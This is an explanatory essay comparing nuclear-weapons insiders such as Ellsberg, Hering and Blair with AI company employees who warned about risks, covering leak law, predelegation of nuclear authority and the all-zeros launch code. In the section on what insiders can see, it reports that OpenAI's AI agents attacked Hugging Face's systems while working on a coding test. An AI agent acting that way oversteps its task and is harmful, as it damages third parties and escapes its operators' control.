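# Nuclear insiders who leaked and AI company employees who warned

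## What is the difference between leaking, warning and whistleblowing?

Daniel Ellsberg was an American defence analyst who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded largely by the US Air Force. He is best known for giving newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. He had also copied at least as many pages about nuclear war, according to *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age* (Norris, 2018). His brother hid the nuclear pages from the FBI in a town dump, but a tropical storm buried them and they never reached the public.

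Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. TIME reported that he risked losing about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company after leaving.

Both men were insiders, people who know through their jobs about a danger the public doesn't know about. Journalists have called both of them whistleblowers, but that word covers several different acts. Disclosing the same fact can bring an insider legal protection or a prison sentence, depending on how they disclose it.

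### Leak, public warning and protected disclosure

Leaking means giving out secret documents or facts without permission. American statutes do not use the word. The nearest phrase in the U.S. Code is "unauthorized public disclosure of classified information", which means disclosure to a journalist or media organisation. Scholars have not settled on a definition. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of how the US government handles leaks, starts from a narrow one, in which a government insider gives confidential information to a journalist, outside any formal process, and expects to stay anonymous. A signed memoir is not a leak under that definition, because everyone knows who wrote it. The first, broader definition is more useful for comparing nuclear and AI insiders, since some people give away secrets under their own names.

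Pozen, who interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, argues that much of what people call leaking is partly authorised. Senior officials condemn leaks in general but find many of them convenient.

A public warning is an insider's public judgement about a danger, made without releasing secret documents. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks of AI included human extinction and that the companies held important information about those risks, but they published none of that information. Public warnings are usually weak in this way, because readers have little to check and must rely mostly on the speaker's position and track record. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only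 one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the news article that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories gave so little detail because their agreements with their employers forbade them to say more.

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content and on who receives it. *What Is Whistleblowing?*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, explains the rules for those agencies' staff. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of wrongdoing, which includes breaches of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority and a "substantial and specific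 danger to public health or safety". A disagreement about policy does not count. The danger standard is important for both nuclear weapons and AI because it can cover a serious, identifiable hazard even where nobody has broken a law.

The employee must then take the information to an authorised recipient, such as a supervisor, an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency) or, through the proper channels, Congress. Journalists are not authorised recipients, and an employee who gives them classified information may face criminal penalties, no matter how serious the danger is.

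Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or another penalty that an employer imposes because someone made a report. For intelligence staff, it can be a decision about their security clearance, as ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* explains. Someone who loses a clearance usually cannot keep doing the job. At a company, retaliation may mean the loss of shares. The two sides often disagree about whether a penalty was retaliation. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking. Aschenbrenner says the company was looking for a reason to fire him after he sent its board a memo about weak security.

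One person can leak, warn and blow the whistle, and Ellsberg came close to doing all three. In 1961 he briefed the new Kennedy administration on what he had learned about control of nuclear weapons, according to UMass Amherst. He was reporting to people with the authority to act, as in a protected disclosure, although today's protections did not yet exist. Ten years later he leaked the Pentagon Papers. He then spent decades giving speeches to warn the public about the danger of nuclear war.

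Leaking, warning and whistleblowing are labels for acts rather than people, and legal protection for one act does not extend to another. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that plays down its own tests showing that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. An employee who took those results to a government agency could be making a protected disclosure, if a statute covered it. If the same employee told an interviewer that the company was reckless, that would be a public warning, and posting the test report online would be a leak. The company might lawfully fire the employee for the leak even if the law protected the disclosure to the agency.

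People ignore these distinctions in ordinary speech. Undark described Ellsberg as perhaps the "premier whistleblower of all time" for an act that ODNI's rules would treat as an unauthorised disclosure. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post on X warning that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) also called him a whistleblower, for publicly stating a judgement. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "whistleblower" in a news story whether anyone disclosed secrets or whether the law protects the speaker.

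### State secrecy and company secrecy

The two groups of insiders also face different kinds of secrecy. A government can classify information, which makes it a crime or a disciplinary offence to disclose it without authority. Under the main American statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, a person who discloses national defence information can go to prison for up to ten years. Sentences for several charges can add up, and Ellsberg faced a maximum of 115 years, according to the Concord Monitor. Separate laws cover data about atomic energy. Pozen notes that no court has accepted the defence that the government should not have classified the information.

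Prosecutors have seldom used these powers. Pozen counted roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the media in the 96 years up to 2013, eight of them under President Obama. The government can also take the milder steps of withdrawing a security clearance or going to court to enforce the secrecy agreements that its employees sign. It has very little power over the newspaper that prints a leak, so the legal risk falls almost entirely on the source.

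A company cannot classify information, so it relies on contracts, trade secret law, pay and the power to dismiss. Nearly everyone in the technology industry signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal the employer's confidential information. Trade secret law lets a company sue a person who passes on commercially valuable knowledge, but that person risks prison only if prosecutors treat the act as theft. Pay can be the strongest control, because AI companies give staff much of their pay as shares. The shares an employee has already earned are called vested equity.

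In one respect, a company's contract can restrict more speech than the Espionage Act. Classification covers facts, so Ellsberg remained free to say in public that American nuclear policy was dangerous. A non-disparagement agreement bars people from criticising an employer, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign one or lose their vested equity, until news reports in May 2024 led the company to apologise and promise not to enforce it. An employee who signed would have agreed not to warn the public, as well as not to leak. Bullock and Arnold add that such an agreement might well fail in court against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet anyway.

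### What insiders can see

Nuclear command and control is the people, rules and equipment through which a country decides whether to use its nuclear weapons and transmits the order. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, describes the steps. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military leaders, who explain the options. The president can choose from prepared war plans in a briefcase that a military aide keeps nearby, and then proves his identity with codes from a card. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, so some analysts think the president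 would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites one estimate that some 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this process.

All of that is public. The plans themselves are secret, as are many details of how the system would work in a war, and the official description can mislead about them. For instance, Ellsberg learned of predelegation, in which a president authorizes military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons without a new order.

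Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff can use a model long before the public knows what it can do. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, companies test each major model internally for months before release, and during that time neither policymakers nor outside auditors can see the dangers it may pose. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices, generally depend on the company for access.

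Staff also learn of accidents that outsiders may never hear about. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, while working on a coding test, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The public first learned of the attack on July 16, when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own (Fortune, 2026). In September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Federal regulation is so light that companies decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by their models, as *AI creators race to understand their creations* (Axios, 2026) pointed out. Readers of *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026),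 published in November, had no way to examine those models.

AI company employees may have less inside knowledge than one might expect. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guessed that a job inside a frontier company would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. Buck thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about how companies train models to behave and what goes wrong when they do. Some secrets have lasted longer than 2.5 months. For example, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

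The estimate is informal and comes from a researcher who talks to company staff all the time, so the gap must be wider for legislators and the general public. Buck also expects the gap to grow if one company gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best models quickly. Still, a nuclear war plan can stay secret for decades, whereas much of what an AI researcher knows about a new model will be public by the time the next one appears. But a company may never publish its incidents and internal decisions.

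### Five points of comparison

A missile officer and an AI researcher have little in common at work, but five questions apply to both.

- What did the insider know? Some people have seen a document or watched a test. Others are forecasting, and a job at an AI company makes a person only somewhat better at predicting whether the technology will end in disaster.
- What evidence did they give? The Pentagon Papers ran to 7,000 pages, which newspapers could read and quote. When Ellsberg finally wrote about the lost nuclear papers, in a book published in 2017, he had to work from memory, notes and whatever the government had since declassified.
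- Whom did they tell? A supervisor, an inspector general, a member of Congress and a reporter can all receive the same fact, and the choice among them largely settles whether the law offers any protection.
- What did they pay? The price may be prison, a career or money, and a risk counts even when the worst does not happen. The kind of money matters too. Kokotajlo put at risk shares that he had already earned, while Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his would have vested.
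- What changed? A disclosure can alter the rules about secrecy and leave the danger where it was. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements gave former staff more freedom to speak, but it did not make any model safer. It is also easy to credit an insider with a reform that was already on its way.

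## What did Daniel Ellsberg know about nuclear command, and why did readers wait until 2017?

Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND as a consultant and joined the staff full-time in June 1959. He and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and might launch a surprise attack. Their job was to make sure that enough American weapons would survive to strike back, since they expected the certainty of retaliation to deter the attack. In a 2017 interview included in NPR's *Remembering Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers* (2023), he recalled working about 70 hours a week that first summer and said that nothing in the world had seemed as important.

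Ellsberg specialised in how people make decisions when their information is incomplete or ambiguous. Nuclear command involved such decisions at every level, from the president down to a pilot on a runway. In 1959 RAND lent him to a study for Admiral Harry D. Felt, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, who allowed the researchers to "talk to anyone, see anything". In 1959 and 1960 they visited every command post in the Pacific, including Hawaii, Guam, Tokyo and Taiwan, according to Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, an online memoir. At Kadena air base on Okinawa, they chose the time of the day's alert drill and watched pilots race to ten planes that carried hydrogen bombs and were ready to take off at ten minutes' notice.

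The Pacific study also led him to the war plan, which was in an annex to the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan. Hardly any civilians knew it existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had forbidden anyone to show it to the secretary of defence or even tell him its name, as Thomas Powers explained in a review of Ellsberg's book for The New York Review of Books.

For much of 1961 RAND lent Ellsberg to the defence secretary's office, where he drafted new guidance for the war planners. A page on his website, *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017), has his full draft of May 9, 1961 beside the censored version that the Joint Chiefs declassified in 1983. His word is therefore not the only evidence of his part in war planning.

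### Who could start a nuclear war

Like most Americans, Ellsberg had thought that only the president could order a nuclear strike. In the Pacific he learned that President Eisenhower had secretly given theatre commanders, who each ran US forces across a large region, advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Eisenhower did this because one bomb on Washington could otherwise have prevented any retaliation, and he had suffered a heart attack and a stroke in office. Ellsberg thought that some such delegation was almost unavoidable.

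He was more worried about what happened further down the chain of command. By his account, Felt had passed the same authority on to subordinates, who could use it if they lost contact with him. Ellsberg found that the links between Washington and Hawaii and between Hawaii and the western Pacific each failed about once a day on average. An officer who heard nothing during a crisis would have had trouble telling a routine breakdown from the destruction of his headquarters.

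At Kunsan in South Korea, Ellsberg met a major with 12 planes, each carrying a bomb equivalent to 1.1 million tons of high explosive. The major said he would send the planes up if he thought they were in danger, and he believed that as base commander he had the right to. Under the rules, the pilots would then fly to a meeting point, circle, and come home if no order to attack arrived.

Ellsberg asked the major what the pilots would do if they reached the meeting point in a real alarm, heard nothing, and knew their base might already be gone. The major thought most of them would come back. But if one went ahead, "they might as well all go", since a war would have started anyway. Once pilots had received a genuine order to attack, the system had no message to recall them. So one nervous major and one pilot who guessed wrong could have started a nuclear war without breaking into anything or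 forging a code.

Ellsberg thought the technical safeguards were weak too. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, an extract from a New York Magazine profile, mentions that the eight-digit launch code for Minuteman missiles was "purportedly" all zeros for decades. Those missiles entered service in 1962, so he can't have learned this on his Pacific tours. The Kunsan conversation is therefore better evidence of what he saw for himself.

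### What the declassified papers confirm about predelegation

For a long time, readers had no way to check any of this. That changed with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Archive, a research group at George Washington University, had spent years asking the government to declassify the papers. They date Eisenhower's decisions as follows:

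- In late 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory.
- In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines.
- In late 1959 he approved detailed instructions for senior commanders.

The main text of the instructions came out three years later, with some passages still secret. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, pointed out that the instructions applied to more than a nuclear attack. If Soviet-bloc forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons and the president was out of reach, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority lasted only until he could contact the president or a successor.

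Ellsberg was therefore right about the existence of predelegation and the reason for it. His date of 1958 falls between the guidelines and the final instructions. The evidence on the Pacific is thinner. Burr's summary names the commanders for Europe, the Atlantic and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and adds "among others" without mentioning Felt. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had seen an authorisation for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's own handwriting, but these releases do not include it.

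The released papers neither prove nor disprove that Felt passed the authority down, but they suggest that doing so would have gone against the president's wishes. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that giving the power to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Another release from the National Security Archive records his concern that commanders should not delegate further without his specific approval. If Ellsberg was right about Felt, Eisenhower's precautions failed in the Pacific, perhaps without his ever knowing.

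Ellsberg says that in January 1961 he told McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's new national security adviser, about predelegation. That same month, Bundy warned Kennedy in writing that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he couldn't reach the president. Bundy could have heard about the problem from someone else, but the timing of his warning also supports Ellsberg's story. Kennedy left the predelegation instructions in force.

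### A war plan that could not spare China

In December 1960 the military completed its first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which combined the nuclear plans of the Air Force, Navy and Army. Ellsberg objected that it allowed for only one kind of war. The planners had considered three ways a war might begin. A conventional fight in Europe might escalate until the United States struck first, the United States might try to strike before a Soviet attack that looked imminent, or it might retaliate after a surprise attack. The plan had the same list of targets for all three. Only the number of available weapons would differ, and the commanders would hold none in reserve.

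The list included China's cities, even if China had nothing to do with the war. Powers says this was because the planners could handle only one plan at a time. A president who wanted to fight the Soviet Union alone had no prepared way to do it.

Documents obtained by the National Security Archive show that the head of the Marine Corps also complained at the time that the plan put all the Communist countries on a single list for attack, whether or not they had joined the war. This part of Ellsberg's account is therefore well supported by other sources. Ellsberg pressed for an option that left China out, and when Powers first met him in 1986, Ellsberg began by saying that he had got China off the automatic target list.

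The plan would not have protected the United States either. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that even a U.S. first strike would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces, according to Unredacted (2011), the National Security Archive's blog. The Soviet Union would still have had enough weapons to devastate the United States and its allies.

### How the Joint Chiefs arrived at 600 million deaths

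In the spring of 1961 Ellsberg drafted a question asking the Joint Chiefs how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the Chiefs carried out their plans for general war. Air Force planners had told him that nobody had ever worked this out. He expected the Chiefs either to admit this or to invent a figure that was obviously too low, and either answer would have helped the defence secretary argue for a new plan. He left other countries out of the question so that the Chiefs couldn't ask for more time to study places such as Albania.

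The White House sent the question in Kennedy's name, and the answer came back in about a week. It was a graph on a single sheet of paper, with a straight line rising from 275 million deaths in the first hours to 325 million after six months, as people died of injuries and radioactive fallout. Ellsberg then drafted a second question about the rest of the world, and the Chiefs replied with a table. As he remembered them, the two answers added up like this:

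| Where people would die | Deaths after six months |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 325 million |
| Eastern Europe | about 100 million |
| Western Europe, from fallout | up to 100 million, depending on the wind |
| Neutral countries nearby, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan and India | at least 100 million |

Ellsberg rounded the total to 600 million and called it a hundred Holocausts. The total covered only deaths from American weapons, since the question had not asked about a Soviet counterattack. It also left out deaths from fire, which the planners considered too hard to predict. Ellsberg believed fire would kill more people than anything else, and that a realistic figure would have been a billion or more. Scientists did not work out until the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause worldwide famine.

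He found the speed of the reply almost as disturbing as the number. "The shock was to realize that the Joint Chiefs knew," he told New York Magazine. Other officials had been making similar calculations for years. In 1958 a secret subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated that an American counterattack would kill 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within 30 days, according to *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict* (Burr, 2023).

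Researchers have not found the graph or the table. The closest document is the Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961, written during a crisis over Berlin. It estimated that a full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, for a total of 212 million, compared with the 275 million Ellsberg remembered. Burr notes that the National Archives has yet to process many Pentagon records from the period, so the missing papers may still turn up.

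The declassified report confirms the scale of what Ellsberg described in the Soviet Union and China, but not his exact figures. The rest of his 600 million total, about half, is less certain and depends on a document that only Ellsberg has described so far. The declassified report expected about 2.6 million casualties in Poland, which is hard to reconcile with his figure of 100 million deaths across Eastern Europe. The two estimates may have treated fallout differently, or Ellsberg may have misremembered the table.

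### How reliable was Ellsberg's memory?

The historian Alex Wellerstein took up this question in 2023 on the blog Restricted Data. He had interviewed Ellsberg at length five years earlier and was impressed that Ellsberg, then in his eighties, seemed able to recall exact dates, the wording of documents and the subject lines of memos. Wellerstein thinks the book probably reports faithfully what Ellsberg experienced, but he treats its accuracy as a separate question. For example, Ellsberg may have correctly remembered what a major said in Korea, but the major may have been wrong about his own authority.

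Ellsberg also based much of the book on extensive notes he wrote in the 1970s, so he first recorded much of the story 10 to 20 years after the events rather than more than 50. But nearly everyone else in the book has died, and many of the relevant documents are still secret. Wellerstein wants historians to try to corroborate the account instead of accepting it on trust or dismissing it.

When Ellsberg's book came out, Powers dug up his notes of their 1986 conversations and found that page after page matched it almost word for word. Ellsberg was clearly not embellishing the story for a new audience, although he could have repeated the same mistakes for 30 years.

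### The papers in the dump

Ellsberg copied his nuclear papers along with the Pentagon Papers, hoping that nobody would need to trust his memory. He worked one page at a time, at night over several months, in a small advertising office that belonged to a friend of a friend. Police came twice because the owner had set off the burglar alarm by turning her key the wrong way. On one visit they found Ellsberg and his 13-year-old son at the copier while his 10-year-old daughter cut "top secret" off the pages with scissors. He had brought the children because he expected to go to prison soon and wanted them to see that he was acting calmly.

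Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that the lost nuclear papers were mostly his own notes, with some passages copied word for word from the plans. Newspapers could quote the Pentagon Papers as an official history, but much of the nuclear collection, if published, would have been Ellsberg's description of documents that the government could refuse to discuss.

Ellsberg considered the nuclear secrets more important than the Pentagon Papers but held them back, a decision he called a "tactical judgment", according to Undark. Bombs were falling on Vietnam, and he wanted the Pentagon Papers to have whatever effect they could on the war before he drew attention to nuclear weapons. He planned to release the nuclear secrets after his trial. He expected that to bring further trials and was certain that they would put him in prison for life.

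Meanwhile, Ellsberg's brother Harry kept the nuclear papers, first burying them in his compost heap in a cardboard box inside a green garbage bag. When FBI agents came to look around the heap, he moved the box to the town dump at Hastings-on-Hudson, New York, and marked the place with an old iron stove. In the summer of 1971, Tropical Storm Doria collapsed the slope and moved the stove about 100 yards. Harry and his helpers searched on and off for up to two years, at one point with a mechanical digger. They found many green garbage bags, but not the one with the papers. Wellerstein believes the papers are probably under a housing development.

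In 1973 the judge in the Pentagon Papers trial dismissed the charges against Ellsberg, who had faced up to 115 years in prison, after it came out that officials in the Nixon administration had directed a secret campaign against him. They had tapped his phone and had burglars search his psychiatrist's office for damaging material. Because the case was dismissed over the government's conduct, the court never ruled on whether Ellsberg had been entitled to release the papers, so he had no reason to think the law would protect him if he disclosed nuclear secrets next.

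### Why the book took 46 years

Ellsberg had talked about much of what was in his lost nuclear papers long before 2017. In November 1977 he told a news conference in San Francisco that three presidents had let field commanders order nuclear attacks, and he described the major at Kunsan. The Press' *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), one newspaper report of the conference, ran to about 200 words on page nine of a New Zealand daily. Burr later suggested that the first published reference to the predelegation instructions was perhaps an academic article from 1983, six years after that report. The Concord Monitor wrote that Ellsberg had kept silent about the nuclear documents for 45 years, which may be true of the lost papers themselves but not of much of their content.

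At a news conference in Japan in 1981, Ellsberg said that the US Navy had kept a ship carrying nuclear weapons just off the Japanese coast in 1961, despite a written agreement not to station such weapons there. His first memoir, *Secrets*, included an estimate of deaths from the war plan. His 2009 online memoir included the 600 million figure, Felt's delegation and the daily communication failures. Anyone following Ellsberg closely could have known the main points eight years before *The Doomsday Machine*, but most people weren't, and until 1998 he had no official papers on predelegation to show them.

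When Wellerstein asked why the book had taken so long, Ellsberg said publishers weren't very interested in books about nuclear weapons. Wellerstein was not convinced. Many such books had been published since the 1970s, and fear of nuclear war was intense in the 1980s, when a book on the subject by the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers should have been easy to sell.

Wellerstein suspects that Ellsberg was protecting himself and his family. After escaping one long prison sentence, he joined protests that led to short arrests but avoided anything that might put him in prison for life. By 2017 the events were more than 50 years old, and a prosecutor was less likely to charge a man in his eighties. Donald Trump's presidency had also revived public interest in nuclear weapons.

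Another, simpler obstacle was writer's block. Ellsberg told Powers in 1986 that he was trying to write the book but something was blocking him. He could talk about nuclear war plans all night, and did so twice with Powers, but he froze when he sat down at a typewriter. He overcame the block only by splitting his story into two books, and the one about Vietnam came first.

All of these explanations could be partly true. The storm explains why Ellsberg never made a major nuclear leak, but not why he didn't write the book sooner, since he still had his memory and, by the end of the 1970s, his notes. The legal worry seems the most convincing explanation, because it still affected him in 2017, when his publisher's lawyers were nervous about secret material. The wait also improved the book, because Ellsberg could compare his experience with declassified records, and he admitted that he had badly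 misunderstood the Cuban missile crisis while he was working on it. Even so, Garrett Graff (2018) was disappointed that the book opened with a cache of secret papers and then offered "a travelogue" instead of a new leak.

### The Taiwan study

Ellsberg still had something to leak, because one of the nuclear documents he copied had survived. It was a top-secret, 691-page study of the 1958 crisis, when Chinese Communist forces shelled islands that Taiwan controlled. Morton Halperin, a Harvard academic and RAND consultant, finished the study in 1966. The government had released a version with the most sensitive nuclear passages cut out.

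Ellsberg put the full text on his website in 2017 and mentioned it in a footnote to the book, but he didn't quote it because the lawyers were worried. Hardly anyone noticed. In the spring of 2021, as tension over Taiwan rose again, he took it to a New York Times reporter. Savage (2021), in *Risk of Nuclear War Over Taiwan in 1958*, described what the censors had removed. The top US Air Force commander in the Pacific had wanted permission to use atomic bombs on China at the start of any fighting. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said that if bombing airfields didn't stop the Chinese, the United States would have to strike as far north as Shanghai. He expected nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly Okinawa, and thought the United States should accept it.

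Eisenhower decided to start with conventional weapons, though his officials all expected nuclear strikes to follow quickly unless China backed down. China broke off the attack. Historians already knew that the United States had considered using nuclear weapons, and according to a summary the government declassified in 2001, it had come "fairly close" to doing so. The full study also showed who had argued for using them and how hard they had pushed.

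This time readers could read the document instead of relying on Ellsberg's memory, and its author was still alive. Halperin told the National Security Archive (2021) that there had never been a valid reason to keep any of it secret. When the Archive asked for a review, the Pentagon could not find an uncensored copy.

Ellsberg later told Gosztola (2023) that he had also given the study away before 2021. He said that in 1981 he handed a copy to Tom Wicker of the New York Times, which published nothing from it, and let Japanese politicians translate it. He said he didn't tell Savage about this in case it put Savage off the story. Wicker died in 2011, and the newspaper's 1981 reports from Japan mention the ship but not the study, so Ellsberg is the only source for these earlier disclosures.

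In 2021 Ellsberg was 90 and no longer trying to avoid a trial. He asked the Justice Department to charge him so that he could challenge the Espionage Act before the Supreme Court. The department never did, and he died in June 2023.

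## What did other nuclear insiders do, and what did it cost them?

Ellsberg studied nuclear weapons as an adviser, but most of the other insiders who raised an alarm worked on them directly. They trained to launch missiles, served on submarines, processed plutonium or designed the circuits inside bombs. Some leaked secrets, while others only asked a question or wrote a memo to colleagues.

### Harold Hering's question

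Major Harold Hering flew rescue helicopters for the US Air Force in the Vietnam War. By 1973 the Air Force was moving pilots of his age to desk jobs, so he trained instead as a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Launch officers worked in pairs in underground bunkers. If an order came, each would decode it, they would compare results, and both would turn their keys at the same moment. Both carried pistols in case one tried to force the other.

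Hering told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that these checks satisfied him. But the course covered no checks on the person who gave the order, and a class discussion of striking first made him uneasy. After class, he asked the instructor what would happen if a president made an irrational decision. The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

In his letter, Hering said that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be relying on blind faith in one man's judgement. The Air Force pulled him from training about six days before graduation. Superior officers told him to have more faith in the country's leaders and said he did not need to know the answer. He replied that he did, "because I am a human being", according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). At one hearing, an official offered to tear up the question and forget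 the matter, but Hering still wanted an answer.

He eventually asked for a different job. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel, stopped him from flying, took away his top-secret clearance and permanently disqualified him from work with nuclear weapons. He appealed for about two years and wrote to members of Congress and the president. After his last appeal failed, the Air Force made him retire.

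General Russell Dougherty, who ran the Strategic Air Command, gave a different account. He said he had read the whole record and that Hering attached a personal condition every time he promised to turn his key, such as whether he thought the order legal or a launch necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false. He read out passages of his letter that support him on the main point, because he promised to obey, but they also mention his doubt about receiving an "invalid, unlawful order". A commander could reasonably have worried about that doubt, because nuclear deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the crews will fire, as a former launch officer explained in the same programme.

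The Air Force was also in an awkward position because no such check existed. Within a year of Hering's question, President Nixon, under pressure from the Watergate scandal, told two congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 60 million people would soon be dead. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the president. If that report is right, Schlesinger improvised the kind of safeguard Hering had asked about.

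Hering became a long-distance lorry driver and later a Salvation Army counsellor, and he volunteered on a suicide helpline. In the 1980s he spent 16 months alone with a cat. "I thought my actions were proper, but felt shame," he told Ron Rosenbaum, who wrote the Slate article. He missed flying and regretted the lost promotion, but said he would ask the question again.

### Bruce Blair and the eight zeros

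Bruce Blair was a launch officer while Hering was training to become one. From 1972 to 1974, he served in a bunker that controlled ten Minuteman missiles and could take control of 40 more, according to the National Park Service. He then spent the rest of his life studying nuclear command and control, at institutions including Brookings and Princeton, and campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons.

One of his main subjects was launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. The argument for it is that missiles in silos are easy targets, so a president who waits may lose them. But the warning may be false, and nobody can call the missiles back.

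Officially, the United States could absorb a first strike and then decide what to do. Blair (2014) quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the people running the system had never accepted this. He said they had built procedures that pushed the president towards launching early, so that holding back would have taken far more willpower than going ahead. Butler's support matters because critics could not dismiss him as a junior officer whose experience was limited to one bunker.

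Blair's best-known claim was that the Strategic Air Command had set the launch code for Minuteman missiles to 00000000. In 1962 President Kennedy had ordered stronger safeguards against unauthorised launches, and the Air Force fitted Minuteman launch centres with a panel that had to show the right eight-digit code before the missiles would accept a launch command. Blair said in a 2004 essay that the Strategic Air Command used all zeros because it worried more about delay in a war than about a rogue crew. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's account of telling this to Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, who asked, "Who the hell authorized that?"

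The code was supposed to stop launch officers from firing missiles without an order, but it could not do that when every crew knew it was all zeros. Two officers still had to turn their keys, so the zeros did not allow a passer-by to start a war. Blair told Rosenbaum that he had even worked out how to launch missiles on his own. The details are shaky, as the Slate article gives the number of missiles as 200 in one place and 150 in another.

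In 2013, a story spread that the code to enable Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the Air Force replied that crews had never used such a code.

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 manual has a picture of the panel with every switch at zero, and an instruction that this was the setting "under normal conditions". Crews might still have changed the code before a launch, but the launch checklist only required them to flip a switch beside the code and had no step for entering new digits. The 1978 checklist included a step for entering an unlock code, which the crew would receive with the launch order.

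The most convincing evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the bunker. Crews must therefore have had the code until then, whatever the digits were. Together with the manuals, this makes Blair's account much more believable than the denial, at least for the 1970s. His claim that the zeros went back to 1962 depends more on his word.

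The change came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would have more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. It then needed a real lock, because the sleeping officer could not supervise the one who was awake. Blair said that crews had been napping all along, against the rules.

A 2004 internet post, *The secret code is 00000000*, partly defended the Air Force. It argued that the government had developed coded locks mainly to stop outsiders from seizing and using weapons, so it was unsurprising that the Air Force put speed first in its own silos. This may explain the decision, but it does not support what the Air Force told Congress.

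Blair lost far less than Hering. He had left the Air Force before he became a critic, and he built a career on his expertise. He told Radiolab that some of his studies were so highly classified that the Pentagon stopped him from reading them.

### Valery Yarynich and the Dead Hand

Colonel Valery Yarynich was a communications specialist in the Soviet missile forces. In 1984 his superiors assigned him to perfect Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had killed the Soviet leadership. The system, often called the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. A few duty officers in a deep concrete bunker would have decided whether to launch. If they chose to launch, rockets would have broadcast the order to the surviving missiles.

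Perimeter was meant to make a hasty launch less tempting, since leaders who trusted it would not have to fire on the first report of an attack. But it could deter the United States only if the Americans knew about it, so Yarynich thought his government's decision to keep it secret was "utter stupidity", as the journalist David Hoffman recalled in a tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012).

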